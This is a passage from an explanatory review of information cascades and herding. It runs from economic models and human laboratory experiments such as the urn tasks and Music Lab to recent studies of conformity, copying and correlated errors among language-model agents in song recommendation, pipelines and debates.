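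*Information Revelation and Strategic Delay in a Model of Investment* (Chamley and Gale, 1994) analyses this problem for investors. Some investors receive an opportunity to invest, and more receive one when conditions are good, so having an opportunity is itself a favourable signal. They can invest at any time, but waiting is costly. Investing at once can't be stable for everyone, because one investor could wait briefly and learn the truth from the others. Nor can everyone waiting for one period be stable, because the wait would be costly and reveal nothing. In the symmetric equilibrium, each investor therefore invests with some probability and otherwise waits.

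Chamley and Gale find that in large groups, a period of low investment gives way to either a surge or a collapse. Adding more investors eventually increases only the number who wait and doesn't make information arrive any faster. If investors can respond to each other very quickly, the game ends soon, and herding sometimes causes investment to collapse. Herding can't occur if they have to wait longer between decisions.

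Letting agents wait can also put the best-informed agent first. In a 1997 model by Zhang, which the review describes, agents know how accurate their own signals are but not how accurate the others' are. Those with better signals have less to gain from waiting, so the agent with the best signal acts first. Everyone else follows immediately, so the group's choice depends on one signal, as it does when a designer puts the most accurate agent first. Sgroi's *The Right Choice at the Right Time* reports a laboratory test in which participants chose when to act, and cascades were common and sometimes wrong.

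In Wang's 2017 model, also covered in the review, sufficiently patient agents can end up acting one at a time rather than in a rush, much as they would in a fixed order, until a cascade starts. Then either everyone still waiting invests or none of them ever does.

### What if agents are not Bayesian?

Few people would do agent 3's calculation in their heads, but simpler reasoning can make cascades worse. *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings* (Eyster and Rabin, 2010) studies agents who treat each earlier choice as if it reflected only that agent's private signal, forgetting that the earlier agents were also learning from one another.

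In the A-or-B example, naive agents fall into a cascade just as quickly as Bayesian ones, because they too see two choices of A as outweighing one signal for B. But their confidence keeps growing. After ten choices of A, they think they have seen ten independent signals, which would make the odds 1,024 to 1 in favor of A. One public signal for B would break a Bayesian cascade, but not this one.

Naive agents can also get stuck where Bayesian agents never would. In Eyster and Rabin's model, private signals can have any strength, and each agent reveals exactly how confident it is. Suppose the first five agents have signals of the same strength as before, two for A and then three for B. The table shows how likely each agent thinks A is.

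| Agent | Signal | Bayesian agents | Naive agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | A | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | B | 67% | 80% |
| 4 | B | 50% | 94% |
| 5 | B | 33% | 99.6% |

By the fifth agent, the evidence favours B, but the naive agent is almost certain of A. It has counted the first signal eight times, because the opinions of agents 2, 3 and 4 also contain it. In general, naive agent $t$ counts an earlier agent $k$'s signal $2^{\,t-1-k}$ times, so the first signal has as much weight as all the others combined.

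In Eyster and Rabin's simulations, naive agents became certain of the wrong answer in about 11% of runs. Bayesian agents in the same setting eventually learn the truth. A Bayesian agent that starts with even odds has at most about a 1% chance of being 99% or more sure of a false answer, whatever the schedule.

Eyster and Rabin also consider three naive agents who take turns indefinitely and receive a new signal each time. Each agent would eventually learn the truth by ignoring the other two, but if they listen to each other, all three may become permanently convinced of the wrong answer. Agents in a round-robin debate take turns in the same way, though they may not receive new evidence between turns.

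Other errors help the group. If agents are slightly overconfident in their own signals, they follow them when the evidence is evenly balanced instead of tossing a coin. This lowers the chance of a wrong cascade from 2/7 to 1/5. Real groups can therefore do better or worse than Bayesian ones, depending on whether their members trust their own evidence too much or count other people's opinions too often.

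## What happened when people decided in sequence?

In the cascade model, learning stops once one option leads by two choices. People in laboratory experiments often follow such a lead against their own evidence, but some refuse to, and their choices give new information to everyone later in the sequence.

### Guessing the urn

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published the best-known early test in 1997. The experimenters picked one of two urns, and six people guessed in turn which one it was. Each person privately saw one ball from the chosen urn, which indicated the right urn two times in three. They also knew the earlier guesses, but not which balls the earlier guessers had seen.

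Cascades were common. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues report in *Self-correcting Information Cascades* that a cascade formed and lasted to the sixth person in 64% of 45 sequences, and formed but broke in another 27%. When a person's own ball contradicted the cascade, they followed the ball more than a quarter of the time.

A sequence of six people is too short to show what happens after a cascade breaks, so Goeree and colleagues ran sequences of 20 and 40 students at Caltech and UCLA. A die roll picked the urn, each student drew one ball, and a computer showed every guess to the whole room as it came in. A correct guess earned $1.00 and a wrong one $0.10. The researchers counted a cascade whenever one urn led by two informative guesses.

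| Signal right | People in line | Sequences | Cascade lasted to the end | Cascades per sequence | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 in 9 | 20 | 116 | 5 | 3.5 | 2.4 guesses |
| 5 in 9 | 40 | 56 | 0 | 7.5 | 2.0 guesses |
| 6 in 9 | 20 | 90 | 12 | 3.0 | 3.3 guesses |
| 6 in 9 | 40 | 60 | 8 | 3.7 | 7.8 guesses |

With fully rational agents, practically every sequence should have had one cascade that lasted to the end. Only 25 of 322 did.

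Of the people who broke a cascade, 84% held a signal against it, so a break gave the next person evidence about the breaker's signal. About three-quarters of the choices made immediately after a break matched the chooser's own signal.

This corrects a group's mistake more often than it causes one. When signals are right two times in three, two-thirds of newcomers get a signal that contradicts a wrong cascade, but only one-third get one that contradicts a right cascade. In the 40-person lines with these signals, wrong cascades lasted 5.5 guesses on average and right ones 8.3. Averaged over all four settings, fewer than 6% of the right cascades that broke were replaced by a wrong one, while more than 21% of the wrong cascades that broke were replaced by a right one. Correction was still slow, because nearly four in five of the broken wrong cascades formed again on the same wrong urn.

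Goeree and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which people make mistakes, but make costly ones less often. Someone who thinks A is right with probability $\pi$ chooses it with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\lambda(1-2\pi)}}$$

where $\lambda$ measures how sharply people respond to the odds. At $\lambda=0$ they choose at random, and at very high values they always take the better bet. At $\lambda=5$, someone who is 56% sure of A chooses it 65% of the time, and someone who is 75% sure chooses it 92% of the time. Because a private signal always shifts $\pi$ a little, every choice reveals something, and an endless line eventually learns the truth. In the strict sense of the term, such a group never enters an information cascade at all.

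### Do people follow others too little?

In *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, Weizsäcker (2010) pooled data from 13 such experiments. When following others was the better choice, people usually failed to do so. On average, they went against their own signal only if the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, even though anything above 1 to 1 should have been enough.

In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on Weizsäcker's study, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) found the same bias but a smaller one. Weizsäcker had used how often each choice turned out right in the data to work out when following others was the better choice. Luck distorts those frequencies when an experiment has few repetitions. Based on the frequencies in four experimental conditions, the first person in line, who has nobody to follow, might do better by going against their own signal.

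Ziegelmeyer and colleagues instead used the true odds from the instructions, on 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people. When following others was the better choice, people did so 60% of the time, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's study. They became as likely to follow as not once following had a 61% chance of being right, rather than Weizsäcker's 68%. When their own signal was the better guide, they followed it 92% of the time. Their mistakes also cost them little money, since even where they should have followed others, they earned 87% of what perfect choices would have brought. The same team found almost no bias in a further experiment with almost 20,000 decisions in a single design.

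The size of the threshold affects whether cascades hold. Suppose two people have just chosen A and your own signal is for B. If people follow their own signals when the evidence is evenly balanced, the probability that A is right is 56% when signals are right five times in nine, 67% when they are right two times in three, and 75% when they are right three times in four. Someone with a threshold between 61% and 68% would nearly always refuse to follow in the first case, waver in the second and follow in the third. The experiments fit this well. Cascades collapsed constantly with the weakest signals, while 28 of 30 lasted to the end in one extra session with signals that were right three times in four.

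So better private evidence makes a wrong cascade less likely to start, but it also gives people more reason to follow one once it has started.

### The same songs in parallel worlds

In 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published the Music Lab, a study of choices that, unlike those in urn experiments, have no correct answer. Visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs they had never heard of and download the ones they liked. The researchers split the visitors into separate "worlds". In eight influence worlds, people saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song, and in one independent world they saw no counts. The first experiment arranged the songs in a random grid, and the second listed them by number of downloads.

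The eight influence worlds would have produced much the same hits if the songs' quality alone had determined success. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which compares a similar experiment with language models to the original data, describes how the researchers measured the difference between worlds. For each song, they calculated its share of all downloads in each world, then averaged the gap in share over all 28 pairs of worlds. A song with 10% of the downloads in one world and 2% in another has a gap of 8 percentage points for that pair. Success was less predictable in the influence worlds than among independent listeners, and more unequal, with a few songs getting more of the downloads. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment.

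Putting popular songs at the top in the second experiment, though, both showed people what others had chosen and made those songs easier to find. Hashemi and colleagues note that the human visitors strongly favoured certain positions on the page, so some of the extra effect may have come from the layout rather than from deference to other listeners. In the first experiment, a song's appeal in the independent world predicted its later downloads better than the choices of the first 30 visitors did, but in the second it predicted them less well than those early choices.

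The Music Lab experiments are usually taken to show that hits are partly due to chance. Van de Rijt, in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, examined what happened to these chance hits afterwards. Hashemi and colleagues applied his test to the original data. They split each world's downloads into an earlier and a later half, and compared each half's ranking of songs with the ranking in the independent world. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly, rose from 0.63 to 0.77 in the first experiment and from 0.58 to 0.66 in the second. It rose in 15 of the 16 worlds.

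Van de Rijt also reanalysed studies in which the displayed information initially heavily favoured the worse option. These covered crowdfunding, product reviews, wine tasting and Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, as Yang and Grenier describe in *How Social Influence Shapes Collective Intelligence in Binary Choices*. The better option gained ground in every study. Van de Rijt then ran a new experiment until each option's share stopped changing, and the better option eventually won every trial.

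The meaning of "better" varies by study. For songs, it means only that people who saw no download counts liked them more. The Music Lab data therefore show popularity drifting back toward an independent baseline of taste, which can't be right or wrong.

A single false vote can have a lasting effect on a comment's rating. Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor (2013) gave randomly chosen comments on a social news site one up-vote or down-vote when they first appeared. The up-vote made the next reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up, and it raised final ratings by 25% on average. Readers corrected the false down-votes, however, so a general tendency to copy wouldn't explain the results.

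### Better individuals, worse majorities

*Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making* (2020), by Vincenz Frey and Arnout van de Rijt, tests whether groups do better when their members cannot see each other's choices. Groups of 10 to 14 people answered 30 questions with two options each, such as which of two shapes is larger or when the French Revolution started. They answered one at a time, and either saw how many earlier people had chosen each option or saw no information about earlier choices.

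The main analysis covers the 25 questions that most people got right when they answered alone. In the session counts in Frey and van de Rijt's appendix, the majority was correct 179 times out of 200 when people could not see earlier answers, and 160 times when they could. The independent condition did better in seven of the eight sessions and tied in the other. Yet individuals answered more accurately when they could see earlier answers.

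Yang and Grenier show how answering in sequence can produce more right answers but fewer correct majorities. Suppose three groups of three people each have two members who would be right alone. That makes six right answers out of nine and three correct majorities. If they answer in sequence, two groups may start with a right answer that persuades their third member. The other group starts with its one mistaken member, who persuades one of the others. There are now seven right answers but only two correct majorities, because the extra right answers are in groups that would have had a correct majority anyway.

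The effect on majorities can reverse on questions that most people get wrong alone, such as whose wife Helen of Troy was. Of those answering alone, 63% didn't know.

| Questions | Group | Correct majorities, answering alone | Correct majorities, seeing earlier answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people right alone | 10–14, laboratory | 89.5% | 80.0% |
| Most people wrong alone | 10–14, laboratory | 35.0% | 57.5% |
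| Most people wrong alone | 15, online | 37.7% | 37.1% |
| Most people wrong alone | 100, online | 9.0% | 30.0% |

A large independent vote on a misleading question is almost always wrong, so a lucky early answer can hardly make the result worse. The evidence here is weaker than the rest because the laboratory sessions included only five such questions, the difference in those sessions could be chance (p = 0.075), and online groups of 15 showed no difference.

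Frey and van de Rijt also had online groups of 100 answer in sequence. On easy questions, early mistakes eventually disappeared. On difficult ones, wrong early majorities were "never corrected, not even after 100 subjects", according to *When the wisdom of the crowd turns negative* (2020), a summary from the European University Institute.

### When does a wrong majority shrink?

At first sight this clashes with van de Rijt's finding that the better option always recovers. A formula from Yang and Grenier suggests how the two fit together. Suppose a share $I$ of people would choose the wrong answer alone, and a share $y$ of those who have answered so far did choose it. If people put weight $w$ on what others chose, the next person picks the wrong answer with probability

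$$(1-w)\,I + w\,\frac{y^2}{y^2+(1-y)^2}.$$

The fraction on the right is larger than the majority's actual share. If 70% chose an answer, for example, the fraction is 84%. A wrong majority shrinks when the formula gives less than $y$ and grows when it gives more.

When $w=0.65$ and 70% of a group has answered wrongly so far, the next person errs with probability 65% on a question that 30% of people get wrong alone. The wrong majority therefore shrinks and eventually disappears. If 45% of people get the question wrong alone, the next person errs with probability 71%, and the wrong majority grows slightly and settles at about 73%. People rely on each other equally in both cases, so a modest difference in difficulty determines whether the group recovers or stays wrong.

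In the 100-person groups, earlier answers influenced the second fifty people more strongly than the first fifty, as would be expected if people trust a large sample more than a small one. This favors whichever answer is ahead when the second fifty begin.

The formula explains well how self-correction can fail, but it is weaker as a measurement of people. Yang and Grenier chose different weights to reproduce different experiments. In their simulation of the laboratory groups, three earlier answers count as much as a person's own judgement, while in the online simulation about twelve do. Because the weights could be adjusted this much, matching the published results is only a modest test of the formula.

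### Revising at the same time

Yang and Grenier report that Becker and colleagues tested synchronous revision in 2022, using two-option questions that everyone first answered alone. Revising made the group more accurate when more than half its members were right at the start, and less accurate when fewer than half were. On easy questions, the kind of information that had made majorities less accurate in Frey and van de Rijt's sequences helped.

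Much of the difference comes from the answer the group starts with. On a question that 30% of people get wrong alone, the first speaker in a sequence is wrong 30% of the time, and everyone else hears that answer before giving their own. If 21 people answer alone, the majority is wrong only 2.6% of the time. Because later copying amplifies the initial answer, it is much less likely to spread an error when it starts from the whole group's independent vote than from one person's guess.

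Yang and Grenier also compared the spread of outcomes on questions that 40% to 60% of people get right alone. In three sequential experiments, groups that saw earlier answers fell into two clusters, one mostly right and the other mostly wrong. In the synchronous experiment, such groups formed a single cluster. But that experiment had only two rounds of revision, and in the model a synchronous schedule also produces two clusters if people keep revising for long enough. A synchronous schedule may therefore lose some of its advantage in long discussions, though nobody in these experiments revised for that long.

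Studies of numerical estimates have had less consistent results. Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) let people revise their estimates over several rounds, and found that the estimates moved closer together without the group becoming more accurate. Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) found that group averages became more accurate in networks where everyone had the same number of contacts. In networks with one person at the centre, the group's estimates moved toward that person's estimate, whether or not it was accurate.

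In averaging theory, the group's mean doesn't change if everyone has equal influence, so it improves only if accurate people revise their estimates less than inaccurate people do. Suppose the true value is 100 and two people guess 100 and 140, for a mean of 120. If the accurate person moves a tenth of the way toward the other and the inaccurate one moves halfway, they end at 104 and 120, and the mean falls to 112. If both move equally far, the mean stays at 120. The estimates move closer together in both cases, so a loss of diversity alone doesn't show that a group has become less accurate.

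### What changes from one experiment to the next

These experiments differ in how they reward participants, as well as in difficulty and schedule. Some of Frey and van de Rijt's online participants were paid only for their own answers, while others had a mixed reward. Earlier answers had about a third less influence, measured in log-odds, on those paid only for their own answers. This is somewhat surprising, because people who care only about being right have good reason to use other people's answers. The comparison covers only groups of 15, so it would be worth repeating before basing a theory on it.

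The urn tasks and Music Lab also differ in how much people saw. In the urn tasks, everyone knew the exact order of guesses and how reliable a signal was. Music Lab visitors saw only totals, so they couldn't tell whether a thousand downloads reflected a thousand separate judgements or a few early ones and a lot of copying. Such sparse information makes it hard to discount herding, even for someone who wants to.

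*From preference to dominance*, the largest recent check, pools these designs and reanalyses 294,703 choices between two options by 20,480 people. In almost all the experiments, seeing others' choices could substantially strengthen whichever preference was already dominant, but the worse option could take over in only some of them. The first finding is therefore safer to apply to a new setting. Whether the worse option can take over depends on details that a designer would have to measure. The pooled data are no substitute for repeating the older studies, and the newer work on the Music Lab also reuses the 2006 downloads rather than collecting new ones.

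In the urn tasks, the Music Lab, and Frey and van de Rijt's questions, participants saw what others had chosen but not why. Explanations can greatly change the outcome when an answer is easy to check. Frey and van de Rijt point to research on group problem-solving in which the whole group succeeds if one member finds the solution and can explain it to the rest. If the group had only counted votes, that member would have been outvoted.

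Jurors can share both votes and reasons, but one juror can rarely prove an answer to the others. In the late 1980s, the psychologist James Davis and colleagues ran mock juries that took straw polls, and varied the order in which members voted. They found that a run of identical votes at the start could sway the next voters, even in an evenly split jury. A jury can avoid this effect by taking its first poll on paper.

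## Do language-model agents herd more than people?

Whether language-model agents herd more than people depends on the task. When recommending songs, they followed earlier choices more than people do, but in some trading experiments they followed the crowd less. Herding is hard to measure on questions with a right answer, because copies of one model often make the same mistake without seeing each other's answers.

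Hashemi and colleagues published the song experiment in October 2026 and modelled it on the Music Lab. They generated 48 new songs, so that no model was likely to know them from training, and gave the agents titles and lyrics but no audio. Each agent had an invented age, gender, country and taste in music. The agents acted one at a time. Each picked four songs from the list of titles, read their lyrics, and decided whether to recommend each one.

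The researchers ran 17 separate worlds for each of 13 models. The 1,440 agents in the independent world saw no counts. In each of eight worlds with *weak influence*, 720 agents saw how many recommendations each song had so far, with the titles in random order. In each of eight worlds with *strong influence*, 720 agents saw these counts with the most recommended songs at the top. Each model therefore had 12,960 agents, for a total of 168,480.

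### Measuring a herd

*Divergence* measures how far a world's choices moved from what the same kind of agents choose alone. If song $i$ gets a share $p_w(i)$ of all recommendations in an influence world and $p_{\text{ind}}(i)$ in the independent world, the divergence is

$$D = \sum_i p_w(i)\,\log\frac{p_w(i)}{p_{\text{ind}}(i)}.$$

The first measure is zero if the shares match. The other two were used for the Music Lab. *Unpredictability* is the average gap in a song's share between influence worlds, and *self-correction* is the rise in rank correlation with the independent world from a world's first half to its second.

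Here is an invented example with three songs and two influence worlds.

| Song | Independent world | World 1, first half | World 1, second half | World 1, total | World 2, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 30% | 20% | 80% |
| B | 30% | 30% | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| C | 20% | 60% | 20% | 40% | 10% |

The divergence is 0.21 in world 1 and 0.20 in world 2, so both moved about equally far from independent choices. They moved in different directions, though, which makes the outcome unpredictable. The gaps between the two worlds are 60, 30 and 30 percentage points, or 40 on average. If world 2 had ended up like world 1, the divergence would have hardly changed, but the unpredictability would have been zero. World 1 also moved partway back toward the independent ranking. The songs ranked in exactly the reverse of the independent order in its first half (a correlation of −1), but only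 A and B were swapped in its second half (a correlation of 0.5).

### What happened to the songs

Averaged over the models, divergence was about nine times the human level under weak influence and four times under strong influence. These ratios probably make the difference in behaviour look larger than it is. For small shifts in share, divergence grows with the square of the shift, so tripling every shift multiplies divergence by nine. Divergence also depends on the baseline, and even without seeing counts, the models concentrated on fewer songs than people did. A lopsided baseline has more songs with very small shares, which add more to the divergence if they become popular. A song that rises to 20% adds 1.06 if it started at 0.1%, but only 0.46 if it started at 2%.

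Unpredictability doesn't have this problem, and it shows a smaller gap between models and people. The eight ordinary models were more than twice as unpredictable as people, while the five reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were only modestly more so. All 13 exceeded the human level under weak influence, but Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell slightly below it under strong influence.

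The table gives Hashemi and colleagues' correlations of a song's popularity with its independent appeal and with its share among the first 30 agents.

| Population | Weak influence: independent appeal | Weak influence: first 30 | Strong influence: independent appeal | Strong influence: first 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| Reasoning models, mean | 0.74 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
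| Other models, mean | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

The choices of the first 30 agents predicted later choices better than the songs' independent appeal did for 12 of the 13 models under weak influence and for all 13 under strong influence. A high correlation with the first 30 could arise without copying if those agents simply had the same tastes as everyone else. The evidence of copying is clearer for Gemma 3 4B. Under strong influence, its first 30 agents' choices predicted the rest almost perfectly, while the songs' independent appeal predicted very little.

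Popularity moved back toward independent appeal in 15 of the 16 human worlds. In the model worlds, it moved toward independent appeal in some cases and away from it in others, and the average change under strong influence was close to zero. The researchers note that popularity might still have moved back toward independent appeal in longer sequences.

More capable models herded less. Across the 13 models, the rank correlation between divergence and score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite benchmark, was −0.85 under strong influence and −0.55 under weak influence. The reasoning models averaged 32.0 on the index and the others 11.4, so the correlations don't separate the effect of reasoning from that of general ability. Herding less did not guarantee self-correction.

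The design encouraged agents to rely on the counts. Agents chose which lyrics to read from titles alone, which give little information about a song, and could recommend only the songs they had picked. When the researchers let agents read 12 sets of lyrics instead of four, mean divergence under strong influence fell from 1.19 to 0.75. Lowering the randomness of the ordinary models' sampling didn't reduce divergence.

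### How far the comparison with people goes

Some of the gap between models and people may come from the task, because no people did the models' version of it. The Music Lab's visitors listened to songs, downloaded them, and chose how many to try. Under strong influence, most models also chose almost evenly from all positions in the list, unlike the Music Lab's visitors. If position explains part of the human herding, the gap between models and people in their response to popularity is larger than it looks.

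As in the Music Lab, there was no right answer, so divergence isn't a mistake. Each population used a single model, so teams that mix models were not tested.

In every influence world, the agents chose one after another. The researchers didn't rerun the same agents in reverse order or have a batch of them choose simultaneously before updating the counts. The differences between worlds therefore combine the effect of who went first with randomness in what each agent chose. Running the same agents in several orders, and repeating each order, would separate the two.

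Counting individual agents also overstates the amount of evidence. Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, argue that a population of interacting agents counts as one observation, because each agent's behaviour depends on the others'. By that standard, the song experiment has 208 observations of influence, eight for each model in each condition. This is still enough to establish large differences from the independent worlds.

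### Trading, diagnosis and search

Language models seem less prone than people to herding in markets. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) replicated classic laboratory studies of investor herding and found that models relied mainly on their private information and made more rational decisions than people. In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), prices set by trading models usually settled near an asset's fundamental value, with few of the booms and busts that human traders produce.

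One plausible reason for the difference is how much each agent knows before seeing what others chose. An investor in Hansen and Lee's experiments has private information about the choice, while an agent in the song experiment has only a title.

*Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity* (2025) supports this explanation with a test of nine models. Each model made medical, legal or investment decisions using one private clue and the verdicts of one to three advisers, all with a stated accuracy. The researchers estimated how much weight the models gave each source, where 1 is the weight that Bayes' rule requires. When clues and advisers were right 67% or 70% of the time, the models gave all the evidence too little weight. When clues and advisers were right only 55% of the time, the models gave advisers a weight above 1.55 and their own clue a weight of 0.81.

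In the urn experiments, by contrast, people kept breaking cascades when signals were about this weak. The comparison is loose because the models' advisers had judged independently, while the earlier guessers in the urn experiments had not. Still, it suggests that models are most likely to follow others in the situations where people are most reluctant to.

*Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) counted a guess as copied if it was close to any neighbour's guess from the previous round. By this measure, models copied 77% of the time and people 54%. But the models also tended to start their search in the same place, so some of the guesses counted as copied might have been close even if the models had exchanged no information.

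### Near-total agreement in a pipeline

The same ambiguity affects the most striking claim about error cascades, which comes from a May 2026 position paper by Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology*. They had four agents assess 5,760 invented credit applications. All four ran on the same model and were told to act as a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager or a consumer advocate. In the sequential version, each agent saw the application and everything the earlier agents had written, and the last one made the decision.

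With large models, the agents agreed more than 99.9% of the time and corrected fewer than 0.1% of errors. With small models, they agreed about 90% of the time and corrected 20% of errors. The paper interprets these results as a cascade in which each later agent repeats the first agent's decision, and concludes that larger models make cascades worse.

To support that conclusion, we would need to know how often the four agents agree when they can't see each other. The pipeline adds almost nothing if they already agree on 99% of applications, but it changes a great deal if they agree on 60%. Bajaj and colleagues did run a version in which the four worked independently and a judge combined their recommendations, but they don't report how often the four agreed. Larger models may be more consistent, in which case their agents would agree more often even without a pipeline. The low correction rate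 is also hard to interpret without this baseline, since an agent that would make the same mistake alone can't correct it in someone else.

The paper's better evidence of influence comes from running all 24 possible orders with Llama 3.1 70B. The approval rate ranged from 71.5% to 93.2%, so at least 21.7% of applications got different decisions under the two most extreme orders. Random variation between runs would mostly cancel out over 5,760 applications. Since the agents nearly always agreed within a run, most of them must have approved some of these applications in one order and rejected them in the other, which shared judgement can't explain.

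The paper is inconsistent about the size of this effect, since its main text gives a range of 14 percentage points for the 70B model. The experiment is good evidence that earlier verdicts influenced later ones, but it doesn't establish how many correct judgements they overturned, because a change of verdict doesn't show which verdict was wrong.

In other pipelines, errors survive because later agents have nothing to check them against. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) describes chains such as researcher, analyst, writer and reviewer, in which each agent receives the previous agent's text but no source documents. Without checking, 60.7% of errors survived to the end, and a final check reduced this only to 58.4%. These agents have no private signal to ignore, so checking claims while the sources are still available is more promising than telling the last agent to be sceptical.

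Agents can also fail to use evidence they have. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems and found a median of five recorded steps between a mistake and its first visible symptom. In one system, Magentic-One, 90% of the failed runs contained contradicting evidence that the agents never used. Because the sample included only failed runs, these figures don't show how often agents catch mistakes in time.

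### Copying or shared error?

Copies of a model can make similar errors without communicating. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of separate runs of the same model had an average correlation of 0.68, so ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using models from different companies may not help much, since *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions.

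Forecasters' errors can be highly correlated even when they share no flaw. Two well-calibrated forecasters who both give an event a 70% chance make exactly the same error if it doesn't happen. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement we would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions we compare. For multiple-choice questions, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong. If there are three wrong options and each model picks one at random, they match a third of the time.

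An experiment can separate copying from shared error by asking the same agents to reconsider the same questions for the same number of rounds, with and without seeing each other's answers. The model's own biases affect both conditions, so any difference between them comes from what the agents read.

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) ran synchronous debates in ten groups of three agents, using different combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Compared with a majority vote on the first answers, two rounds of debate reduced accuracy in all ten groups on common-sense questions, in seven on general knowledge and in four on school maths, though many of the changes were small enough to be chance. More agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one than the reverse. Agents were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it,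 and promising a reward for correct answers didn't help.

This is good evidence that debate can make answers worse, but the agents were also reconsidering their answers, and no group reconsidered alone for comparison. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with five GPT-4o agents on questions where their first answers differed. When asked to reconsider without seeing the others' answers, agents changed 37% of their own. Of the answers that stayed the same in that test, 29.3% changed to a peer's answer when the agent saw its peers' answers. The 29.3% figure is a much better measure of copying.

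The copying had little net effect on accuracy. Of those 960 changes, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Across all 4,900 questions, the majority was right 77.35% of the time whether agents reconsidered alone or read their peers' full reasoning, though reading their peers' reasoning used 57% more tokens. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, also found that debate in groups of ten identical small models was no more accurate than reconsidering alone and used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

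Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, measured what copying does to independence. Three copies of a model answered questions, then spent several rounds either debating or reconsidering alone. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the agents' correctness, three agents are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1+2\rho}$$

independent voters. After twelve rounds on questions where the agents had initially disagreed, the debaters were worth 1.02 to 1.07 voters, depending on the model, and the agents that reconsidered alone were worth 1.70 to 2.10. These figures correspond to correlations of 0.90 to 0.97 with debate and 0.21 to 0.38 without. Shared error accounts for the lower range, and reading each other's answers for most of the rest.

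In the main runs, which lasted three rounds, debate led all three agents to agree on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often than reconsidering alone did. Yet for two of the models, majority answers were about one percentage point more accurate after debate than in the initial vote, with no clear change for the third. Both can happen because when the third agent gives in to a wrong two-to-one majority, the group becomes unanimously wrong but its majority answer stays the same. When a two-to-one split became unanimous, the original majority's answer won in 73% to 83% of cases. Copying did harm here mainly by making agreement much weaker evidence that an answer was right.

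Batra and colleagues also found that Llama 3.1 8B became less accurate when it reconsidered its answers alone. Wynn and colleagues used the same model, so some of the accuracy losses in their Llama groups may have come from being asked again rather than from peer pressure. Batra and colleagues tested only models with 8 to 10 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

Studies of long conversations need the same control. Zheng and colleagues gave identical agents an unrelated personality questionnaire before and after 30 rounds of discussion. These agents' answers shifted more than those of agents that had no discussion. Agents that wrote alone for 30 rounds showed about three-quarters of that extra shift, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

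Shared errors also limit how much a group can gain from exchanging answers. In Hao and colleagues' experiment, 49% of the agents that stuck to a wrong answer when reconsidering alone had no peer with the right one, so copying couldn't have corrected their answers under any update schedule.

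## How do parallel rounds, speaking order and reading order change a debate between models?

The schedule of a debate can affect how readily a model changes its verdict. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025, revised 2026) studied more than 30,000 debates and found that GPT-4.1 almost never changed its verdict when it debated moral dilemmas in synchronous rounds. When the models took turns and GPT-4.1 answered second, it usually ended up with the verdict it had just read.

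The main debates paired GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash ("GPT", "Claude" and "Gemini" below). Each model blamed the person who had posted the dilemma, the other party, both or neither, or asked for more information. Each debate ended as soon as the verdicts matched.

| Pair, synchronous rounds | Agreed in round 1 | Never agreed | How often each model changed its verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
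| Claude and GPT | 66.1% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6% | 17.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

These rates include debates that ended in round 1, where neither model had a reason to change its verdict, so they understate how one-sided the longer debates were. When Claude and GPT debated past round 1, Claude changed its verdict in 83% of debates and GPT in 9%. When GPT and Gemini debated past round 1, GPT changed its verdict in only six of 464 debates.

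Claude and GPT tended to settle on GPT's verdict when they answered in parallel, but on Claude's when Claude spoke first. Their independent first verdicts matched only 66% of the time, yet nearly 90% of their debates ended in round 1 when Claude spoke first. GPT must therefore have moved to Claude's verdict on most of the dilemmas where they would have differed.

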